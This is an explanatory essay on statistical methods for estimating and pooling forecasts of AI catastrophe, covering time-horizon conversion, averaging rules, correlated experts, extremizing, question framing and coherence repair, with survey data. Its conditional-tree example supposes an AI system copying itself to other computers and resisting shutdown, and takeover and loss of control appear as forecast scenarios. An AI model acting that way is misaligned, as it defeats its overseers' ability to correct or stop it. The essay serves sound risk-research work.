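Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 covered about 49 years. At a constant yearly rate, it becomes 9.9% over a century, almost the same as Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI. But they define the outcome differently, and the agreement depends on a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI.

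The tournament asked about three dates, so its forecasts can test that assumption. The last column below extends each group's yearly rate for the period to 2030 until 2100:

| Catastrophe forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.10% |
| AI, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3.4% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 4.8% |

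A constant rate fits the nuclear forecasts fairly well, presumably because the weapons already exist. For AI, it produces a risk by 2100 that is less than a twentieth of what the superforecasters forecast. The experts' forecasts work out to a yearly risk of about 0.04% until 2030, 0.24% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15% from 2050 to 2100.

It makes sense for the yearly risk to rise and then fall if the main danger comes from systems that don't exist yet and is greatest soon after they arrive. The yearly risk can also fall just because people survive. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% risk of catastrophe every year. The risk in the first year is 2.5%. After 40 years without a catastrophe, AI is probably harmless, and the risk for the next year is only about 0.6%. Assuming a constant 2.5% would give a 64% chance of catastrophe over the 40 years, but the correct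 figure is 44%.

### Counting from the arrival of advanced AI

A better method is to estimate separately when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be afterwards. The forecaster assigns a probability to each arrival date, multiplies it by the chance of a catastrophe between that date and the end of the forecast period, and adds the results.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives in 2035, 40% in 2050, 20% in 2080 and 10% that it doesn't arrive this century. If it does arrive, she expects a 10% risk of catastrophe, all of it in the following ten years. Her total probability of catastrophe is then zero by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 9% by 2100.

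A breakthrough then convinces her that the 40% belongs in 2035 instead of 2050. Her estimate for 2050 rises to 7%, but her estimate for 2100 is still 9%. Converting the 9% at a constant rate from 2026 would give about 3% by 2050 both before and after the breakthrough. This matches her earlier 2050 estimate only by luck, and it is less than half her new one.

An earlier arrival might also be more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. If she raised her risk estimate for an arrival in 2035 to 15%, her overall estimate after the breakthrough would be 10.5% by 2050 and 12.5% by 2100.

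A survey after the tournament asked for forecasts of this kind. It told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with what those who took the survey had forecast for extinction from AI in the tournament itself:

| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
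| From AI, by 2100, whether or not it arrives | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if it arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if it arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' median rises by one percentage point when the horizon extends beyond 2100, while the superforecasters' median triples. A single rule for converting estimates between time horizons would therefore misrepresent one group's expectations.

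Forecasts conditional on the arrival of advanced AI also stay useful for longer, because a reader can replace the forecasters' arrival dates with her own. Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts in October 2022, and she may now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did. If she is sure that it will arrive by 2070, she could start from the 1% or the 6% instead of the lower figures in the first row. But those conditional forecasts cover extinction from any cause, so adding a separate figure for nuclear war would count some of the same extinctions twice.

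## Combining the estimates of several people

The tournament forecasts are group medians, so they depend on how people's answers are pooled. If five people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 50%, common pooling methods can give figures that differ almost fourfold.

### Three kinds of average

Suppose the five answers are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The *arithmetic mean* is their sum divided by five, and the *median* is the middle one. The *geometric mean of odds* takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. To pool n people's estimates, multiply their odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability:

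pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The pooled odds for the five answers are 0.036, which is a probability of 3.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method as taking the ordinary mean of the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
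| The same, but the lowest is 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| The same, but the highest is 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

When most answers are small, the arithmetic mean depends mainly on the highest ones, while the geometric mean of odds responds to extreme answers at both ends. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, unless someone else answers 100%, which leaves it undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), on pooling the forecasts of AI models, sets it to 50% in that case.

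### Arguments for each average

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, review and classify the many rules that statisticians had proposed by then for pooling opinions. No rule is right for every situation. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out what would have to be true for each common rule to give the correct probability.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the estimates applies and nobody knows which. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might refer to the English city or the American one. If the probability of a yes answer is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. Disagreements about AI may be similar when people start from incompatible theories of how it will develop.

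Toby Ord defended the arithmetic mean in an online discussion about decisions. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 10, and another will be worth either 500 or nothing. One expert puts the chance of 500 at 10%, and a second puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain option. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5. If the second expert had said one in a billion, the geometric figure would fall to about 0.001%, even though the first expert still says 10%. Ord thought it was crazy to let one expert's confidence have that much effect.

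The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, thinks the arithmetic mean discards information that the geometric mean keeps. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000. If the insider changes her answer to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives a probability that falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The larger drop seems right if the insider knows more, but then she should get more weight than the outsider under either rule.

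Sevilla's other main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether people average their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. The order matters for the arithmetic mean. Suppose two people give 10% and 50%, and then learn something that doubles the odds for both. Their estimates rise to 18.2% and 66.7%, with an arithmetic mean of 42.4%. If they had averaged first, to 30%, and then doubled the odds, they would have got 46.2%.

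*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean by arguing that this consistency is undesirable. If two people disagreed about how likely the new evidence was, seeing it should also change how much we trust each of them. If we adjust their weights accordingly, the arithmetic mean also gives the same answer in either order.

Sevilla came to accept the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. He still prefers the geometric mean of odds for people who have each tried to weigh everything they know, and suggests the median when some answers are extreme and there is no good way to exclude them. However, the median can ignore a large minority. If three people say 1% and two say 60%, the median is 1%.

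### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers usually test pooling rules with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using answers from about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

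A forecaster called Simon M got the same ranking from 847 resolved questions on Metaculus, with scores of 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, lowering the three scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122.

Tests on forecasts by AI models give less clear results. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the geometric method scored 0.194 and the median 0.197, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) finds that averaging log-odds doesn't consistently beat the arithmetic mean.

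These results are weak evidence about which rule to use for AI catastrophe, because the Brier score differs little between small probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% scores only 0.0025 worse than a forecast of 0.1%, though it is fifty times as high.

### Pooling before or after combining

When the outcome depends on several steps, the order of the calculation matters as well. Suppose two forecasters, Carol and Dan, each estimate two steps that must both happen, and each thinks the steps are independent:

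| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Dan | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

The mean of their totals is 41%, but multiplying the mean for each step gives only 25%. Now suppose they disagree in opposite directions on the two steps:

| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Dan | 10% | 90% | 9% |
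| Mean | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the means still gives 25%, although both people believe 9%. The mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the *covariance*, which measures how much people who give high answers for one step also tend to give high answers for the other. Here the covariance is +16 percentage points in the first case and −16 in the second. Someone who sees only the mean for each step can't tell the two cases apart.

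This is also why averaging doesn't preserve independence. In the first case, the averages give each step a 50% chance and both steps a 41% chance, so the second step has an 82% chance if the first happens. Neither Carol nor Dan thinks the steps are linked. But if we don't know which of them to trust, the first step happening is a reason to trust Carol more, and she also expects the second. *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) argues against requiring pooling rules to preserve independence.

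With the geometric mean of odds, the result also depends on the order. In the first case, pooling each step and then multiplying gives 25%, but pooling Carol's and Dan's totals gives 17%. In the second case, the two methods give 25% and 9%, respectively.

Even when probabilities only need to be added, the medians for the parts may not sum to the median for the total, because a different person can give the middle answer for each part. In the 2020 survey of researchers, the medians for the three misalignment scenarios summed to less than the median of the respondents' totals. Arithmetic means do sum to the mean total, as long as the same people answer every question.

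Averaging people's yearly risks before converting them to a longer period causes the same kind of error.

It is therefore usually best to calculate each person's total first and then pool the totals. The main exception is when people know about different steps. If Carol studies computer chips and Dan studies arms control, a chain that uses her estimate for the first step and his for the second may be better than either person's own. Also, the links between one person's answers are worth keeping only if they reflect something about the world. If Carol gives high answers to everything because she is gloomy, breaking the links removes an error.

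### Froolow's synthetic forecasts

In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Froolow deliberately broke these links. He surveyed people who follow AI risk about the steps in Carlsmith's argument, then built each synthetic forecast by taking an answer to each step, possibly from different people, and multiplying the answers. About a third of the forecasts were below 1%, while 7.6% were above 35%. His headline estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

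One commenter objected that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. He imagined two people, one who gives 10% to all six steps and one who gives 99% to all six. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Mixing their answers across steps produces mostly forecasts that neither person would make, with an arithmetic mean of 2.6%.

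Froolow agreed that this was the strongest argument against his method. He replied that the correlations in his survey were greater than chance would produce, but mostly involved the question of whether aligning AI will be easy. For the imaginary pair, he preferred the geometric mean of their totals, 0.4%, because the arithmetic mean treats one in a million as though it were about 1%.

Another commenter suggested comparing the synthetic forecasts with the totals people got from their own six answers. Froolow did so:

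| | Mixed answers | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Froolow thought that mixing the answers might have cut the result by about half. He considered this error too large to ignore but too small to ruin the method, since the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The table shows an error of about the size he suggested, but it also shows that his choice of average mattered much more. With the answers mixed, the arithmetic mean is six times the geometric mean.

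Another objection was that people shouldn't bet using the 1.6% figure. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall risk is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Someone who relied on the 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

This objection is right if the distribution describes one person's uncertainty about the world. It is weaker for Froolow's survey, which recorded disagreements between people. Froolow replied that either average was only a summary and that the whole distribution mattered more, because it suggests that most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds.

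A 10% risk can come from a narrow distribution, such as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or a wide one, such as an even chance of 1% or 19%. The width matters for decisions only if we know what makes some worlds safer than others and whether we can change it.

### When people share evidence

So far, pooling has never produced a figure above the highest answer. Sometimes it should. Suppose two people start from a 5% probability of catastrophe, which is their *prior*, and each then finds evidence that raises it to 20%. If the two pieces of evidence are separate, each is a further reason for concern. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for this case:

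combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − prior) / prior

A 20% probability has odds of 1/4, so the combined odds are 1/4 × 1/4 × 19 = 1.19, or a probability of 54%. The factor of 19 is necessary because both people's estimates include the same prior, which would otherwise count twice. Their evidence must be independent both if a catastrophe will happen and if it won't.

If two people each estimate 20% after reading the same report, the second estimate adds no information and the combined estimate is 20%. If half the strength of each person's evidence is shared, measured in log-odds, the combined estimate is 35%. All three averages give 20% in every case, so using any of them amounts to assuming that two people who agree have the same evidence.

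The prior matters as much as the overlap. If the two people had started from 50% instead of 5%, each would have found evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined probability would be only 5.9% if their evidence were separate. The published estimate of 20% alone doesn't show whether the evidence was for or against a catastrophe.

In an extreme example from Ord, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each privately gives the third a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, although every average of the two estimates is 50%.

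Two people's estimates of AI risk could be separate in this way if one had tested models for deception and the other had studied how governments controlled nuclear weapons. If both have mainly read Carlsmith, their estimates are much closer to the 20% case. Treating the estimates of ten such people as separate would raise the combined estimate from 20% to more than 99.999%.

### The effective number of forecasters

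Asking more people helps less when their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n people are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

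If each person's error has variance σ², the mean of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of any two people have correlation r, the variance of the mean's error is instead σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates.

| Number of people | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
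| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between people's errors, a hundred people count as about 3.3 independent people, and adding more would never raise that above 3.33. Adding one outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs to a group of five would add about as much information as increasing the group from five people to a hundred.

Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophe, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. Disagreement isn't proof that r is low. A group's estimates could range from 1% to 50% and still all be too high, or all too low, if everyone relied on the same mistaken assumption about how fast AI would improve.

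### Extremizing

If people have separate evidence, the average of their estimates will usually be too close to 50%. A common correction is *extremizing*, which moves the pooled estimate away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, an estimate of 70% becomes 78% and an estimate of 5% becomes 1.2%.

Satopää and his co-authors explain the reasoning in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). Many pooling methods assume that forecasters are estimating the same ideal probability with random errors, which would make averaging sensible. A *partial-information model* assumes instead that each forecaster knows something different. The average is then too close to 50%, even if each person's forecasts are well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time). For example, if three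 people start from 50% and separate clues bring each of them to 70%, the combined probability is about 93%.

Extremizing gave the best results in Satopää's 2014 test, but the right power depends on the group. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made little difference to the Brier score, while 1.5 improved it. Simon M warned against relying on that result, since Metaculus forecasters had been much too cautious before 2020 but were much better calibrated afterwards. When he chose the power each time using the previous 100 questions, extremizing made almost no difference to the results over the latest 200 or so.

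For AI catastrophe, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Extremizing a pooled estimate of 5% away from 50% lowers it to 1.2%. But if everyone started from 1% and their evidence raised it to 5%, the correction should move the estimate away from 1%, and the same power raises it to 10.7%. There is also no track record for choosing the starting point or the power. If people mostly have the same evidence, there is little reason to extremize. A partial-information model could account for the overlap, but someone would have to estimate how much each person's information overlaps with everyone else's.

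Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a correction that requires less knowledge of the overlap. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of the others' estimates. People who know only what everyone knows will expect others to agree with them, so a gap between the average estimate and the average prediction suggests that private information has moved the estimates away from the shared view. In a simple version, if the estimates average 8% and the predictions average 6%, the corrected figure is 10%, two points further in the same direction.

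The method works badly if people predict one another's answers from a published survey instead of from what they think others know. It also can't correct a mistake that everyone makes when interpreting their private evidence. And it requires predictions that most collections of AI risk estimates, including the Delphi study and Aird's database, don't contain.

### The Delphi panel

Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means in their Delphi study. Means suit the study's format because they sum to 100% across the five levels of harm, while medians might not. But the experts differed most about how much probability to assign to the catastrophic level, so another type of average might have produced quite different figures.

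Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, 34 experts would count as 3.1 independent people and 163 as 3.3, so the larger groups would provide only slightly better evidence. Some correlation is likely, because Saeri and colleagues recruited some participants by asking others to nominate colleagues, and showed everyone charts of the group's answers between rounds. The experts may also have been especially worried about the risks they chose to rate. The published 95% intervals show how much the means might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they leave out any error the experts share.

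The total also depends on whether the experts' estimates are averaged before or after the risks are combined. Suppose two risks each have a mean estimate of 20%, and every expert thinks they are independent. If half the experts give 40% to both risks and the other half give 0% to both, the experts' own estimates of the chance of at least one catastrophe average 32%. If each half gives 40% to a different risk and 0% to the other, the average is 40%. Combining the two means under independence gives 36% in both cases, which matches neither average.

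The study's data are public. If they show which answers came from the same expert, a researcher could calculate lower and upper limits for each expert's total and then average those limits across experts. Each expert's limits would cover only the risks that expert had rated, and experts who rated many risks may differ from those who rated few.

### Aird's database

A database compiled by Aird (2020) shows how hard it can be to pool estimates that nobody collected for that purpose. Seven of its entries on AI give a single figure:

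| Source of the estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | 50% |
| Toby Ord | 10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10% |
| A 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk | 5% |
| A 2017 survey of AI experts | 5% |
| Rohin Shah | 5% |
| James Fodor | 0.05% |

The arithmetic mean is 12.2%, the median 5% and the geometric mean of odds 4.9%. Leaving out Shlegeris's estimate would lower the arithmetic mean to 5.8%.

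It isn't clear what event any of these averages would give the probability of, because the estimates measure different things. Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe by 2120, and the conference's is for human extinction by 2100. Christiano's is the amount by which failures to align AI reduce the expected value of the future, which isn't a probability of catastrophe. Fodor considers only one pathway. An equal-weight average also counts the conference and the survey as one person each, although each figure is the median answer of a group.

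Aird also warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Fodor's estimate, for example, was a direct response to Ord's. But Shah described his 5% as his opinion before taking other people's views into account, which makes it more useful for pooling than an estimate that already includes them. Most of the other entries don't show how much of the estimate comes from the person's own evidence and how much from the other people on the list.

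## Asking questions so that the parts fit the total

The estimates in Aird's database are answers to several different questions, so no pooling method could make them fit together. Someone collecting new estimates can choose the questions, but a person's estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole, even when the parts can't overlap.

### Why naming the parts raises the estimate

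In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation they called *support theory*. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, depending on how much evidence each description brings to mind. They called the strength of that evidence its support, s. Someone who compares A with its alternative B gives A this probability:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

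*Unpacking* a description means naming the cases it covers. This usually increases its support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes the cases more vivid. Suppose that for one forecaster "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, so she answers 10%. She then answers separate questions about a takeover, misuse without a takeover, and a war without either, for which her support is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. If the alternative has a support of 9 each time, her answers are 6.3%, 5.3% and 3.2%, which add up to nearly 15%.

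In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. They put natural causes at 58%. When the question was split up, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which total 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting the question raised the total from 32% to 53%. The true figures were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so splitting improved the first estimate and made the second much worse. So when the parts of an AI estimate add up to more than the total, the mismatch doesn't show whether the parts or the total are wrong.

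### How the list affects the answers

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree with several branches removed. Their answer should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. The 20% that AI researchers gave to "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey may be too low because they similarly underestimated scenarios that weren't listed.

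Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the items on a list, and then adjust too little for what they know. If n is the number of items and w is the weight on the equal split, a simple version is:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

Suppose a forecaster believes that misuse would cause 30% of AI catastrophes, and w is 0.4. If misuse is one of three items on the list, she gives it 31%. If the list instead splits misuse into biological, cyber and other attacks, and keeps the other two items, her answers for the three kinds of misuse add up to 42%. Fox and Clemen found this *partition dependence* in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

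The Delphi panel's answers may have the same problem. Its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an equal split would have put 20% on catastrophe for every risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) provides some evidence of how strong the bias toward an equal split could be. Researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for the worst was 5%. On Fox and Clemen's account, the median respondent can't have put more than a quarter of the weight on an equal split, because a quarter of 20% is already 5%.

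If the Delphi experts did give it a quarter of the weight, an expert who believed 4% would have answered 8%. The 12.8% for false information would correspond to a belief of 10.4%, and the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to a belief of 22%. The list would have inflated the smallest risks and made all 24 look more alike, without much effect on the largest.

The list also affects rankings. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came 8th out of 24, but it came 20th when experts in each field rated severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have come to mind more easily. Weapons and cyberattacks came first as a single category, but if the list had separated them, perhaps neither would have come first.

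Offering ranges can also affect people's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard to choose among ranges of probability for extinction or a similar disempowerment caused by AI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who wrote in their own numbers had a median of 5%. The ranges are only one possible reason for the difference. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the two surveys were more than two years apart, and their wording differed slightly.

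### The tournament's parts and total

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters about several separate causes of catastrophe and also about the total. Hadshar gives their medians for the period to 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
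| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The parts sum to less than the total in both columns, the opposite of what unpacking usually produces. This doesn't show that superforecasters avoid the effect, because the list is incomplete and other causes could account for the missing 1.07 points of catastrophe risk. The medians of the parts also need not add up to the median of the total. The pathogen figures come from a shorter survey held after the tournament, because funders worried that discussing pathogens in the main event might spread dangerous information.

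The extinction column is harder to explain. Taken literally, its figures imply that causes missing from the list make up more than half of the risk. For the period to 2050, AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic causes sum to 0.041%, and adding the pathogen figure for the whole century brings this only to 0.053%. The superforecasters' total by 2050 was 0.3%, almost six times as much. They probably don't believe that more than four-fifths of the risk comes from causes the tournament never named. More likely, people find it hard to distinguish such small probabilities, so 0.3% for everything and 0.03% for AI can each seem reasonable separately. To test this, a researcher would have to add up each forecaster's estimates for the individual causes and compare the sum with that forecaster's total.

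### A part that exceeds the whole

The AI Impacts surveys offer a cleaner test, because they gave versions of one question to researchers chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A narrower version asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause it. Every case covered by the narrower question is also covered by the general one, so the narrower answer should never be higher. These are the results from 2023:

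| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The narrower question got higher estimates. In the previous survey, in 2022, the medians were also 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. Different people answered each version, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the 3.2-point gap between the means, which is about three times its standard error. Support theory offers a simple explanation, which is that the narrower question describes a way for the outcome to happen, while the general question leaves people to think of one. Adding a time limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, as it should.

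AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the answers to the different versions of the question as similar. They are close compared with individuals' answers, which ranged from 0% to 100%. But adding a separate estimate for misuse to the 10% for loss of control would give a total at least twice the median for all AI causes.

The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio (2026), the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean across all three versions was 18.2%, so the other two, which Portfolio doesn't report separately, must have averaged about the same as the general one. If the answers about loss of control were again higher than the general ones, the answers with the 100-year limit must have been lower.

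Another pair of questions in the same round produced a much larger inconsistency. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The corresponding date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain some of it.

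In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The answers to the general and narrower questions give his objection some support, since mentioning one mechanism raised the estimates. But the general question isn't neutral either, because people may forget real dangers when no mechanism is mentioned.

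### Repairing answers that don't fit

Probabilities are *coherent* if together they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a catastrophic takeover, 20% to a catastrophe without a takeover, and 30% to any catastrophe. The first two cover every catastrophe and can't both happen, so they should sum to the third, but they sum to 40%. *Coherence repair* changes the answers as little as possible to make them coherent.

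The usual measure of how far they have moved is the sum of the squared changes. The smallest sum comes from dividing the 10-point gap equally among the three answers, lowering each part by 3.3 points and raising the total by 3.3:

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 20% | 16.7% |
| Catastrophe without a takeover | 20% | 16.7% |
| Any catastrophe | 30% | 33.3% |

This repair improves the forecaster's combined Brier score whatever happens. The sum of her squared errors falls from 0.170 to 0.167 if there is no catastrophe, and from 1.170 to 1.167 if there is one. But the improvement is guaranteed only for the three answers combined. If there is no catastrophe, the forecast for the total gets worse, because the repair raises it from 30% to 33.3%.

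The result also depends on how many parts are listed and whether they can overlap. With k exclusive parts, the repair raises the total by the gap between the parts' sum and the total, divided by k + 1. If the forecaster had instead given 4% to each of ten exclusive parts, they would still sum to 40%, but the repair would raise the total only from 30% to 30.9%. If the parts could overlap, her estimates of 20%, 20% and 30% would need no repair, because they are coherent if both parts happen 10% of the time.

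Subtracting the same number of percentage points from every estimate can reduce small risks to zero. The Metaculus forecasts implied a combined 34.7% for six causes of catastrophe and 30% for all catastrophes. If the causes were mutually exclusive, dividing the 4.7-point gap equally would take more from each than the 0.6% given to nanotechnology. Its probability would have to be set to zero, which no forecaster meant. Scaling all six down by the same proportion would leave it at 0.5%. For rare catastrophes, it is therefore better to measure adjustments in proportions or log-odds than in percentage points.

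Joel Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, extended the method to groups. They look for the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the experts' answers, and experts can skip questions. On real forecasting data, the method was competitive with other ways of combining answers. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, also gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

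Coherence also seems to be a useful sign of accuracy in AI forecasters. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked language models sets of logically related questions and calculated how much a trader could win by betting against their contradictions. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet 40 cents against each, and each bet returns a dollar if that party loses. At least one party must lose, so she gets back at least a dollar for her 80 cents. Models with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the answers were known.

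These results come from questions whose answers researchers could check. They suggest that contradictions are a sign of careless estimates, but coherent estimates can also be wrong, since answers of 1%, 1% and 2% fit together as well as 40%, 40% and 80% do.

### Asking for the total first

A survey can prevent some contradictions by asking for the total and then for each part's share of it, as the cause-splitting surveys did. But the shares still depend on the list, and the total may be too low if people forget some routes. Giving randomly chosen groups different lists would show readers how much the answer depends on the format. For example, misuse might get 30% when it is one item and 45% when it is split into three.

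Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, tried a simpler version with 241 language models. He asked each model AI Impacts' general question, then had it pick the most likely primary cause from a list of four. The median probability was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. The models named loss of control in 88% of their answers, a race between developers in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use almost never.

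Multiplying the 10% by 88% would not give the models' probability of a catastrophe from loss of control, because the 88% is how often they named that cause, not the share of the risk they gave it. A model that gave loss of control a 40% share and each of the other three causes 20% would name loss of control every time. The list also had no "other" option, and its definition of a race included competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, which contributes to loss of control. For the parts to add up to the total, Kauk would have had to ask for the share of the risk from each of the four causes.

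He also doubts that the answers are independent judgements. Of the explanations, 18% mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources, and the models had probably seen published estimates in their training data, so agreement among 241 of them adds little evidence about the risk.

### Conditional trees and cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with *conditional trees* from May 2022 to October 2023. To build one, experts look for earlier events that would change their estimate of the final outcome, then for further events that would matter if the first did or didn't happen. Forecasters estimate the probability of each branch and the probability of the outcome given that branch.

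Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. If it does, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 13%, and if it doesn't, at 3%. Her overall estimate today must then be:

0.20 × 0.13 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.05

If she had answered 5% for the second case instead of 3%, the branches would imply a total of 6.6%, and she would have to change either her stated total or one of the branches. This check is useful because people often say what would make them more worried without noticing that its absence should make them less worried. With her original answers, her estimate would rise by 8 points with a 20% chance and fall by 2 points with an 80% chance. The average change, 3.2 points, measures how informative the question is.

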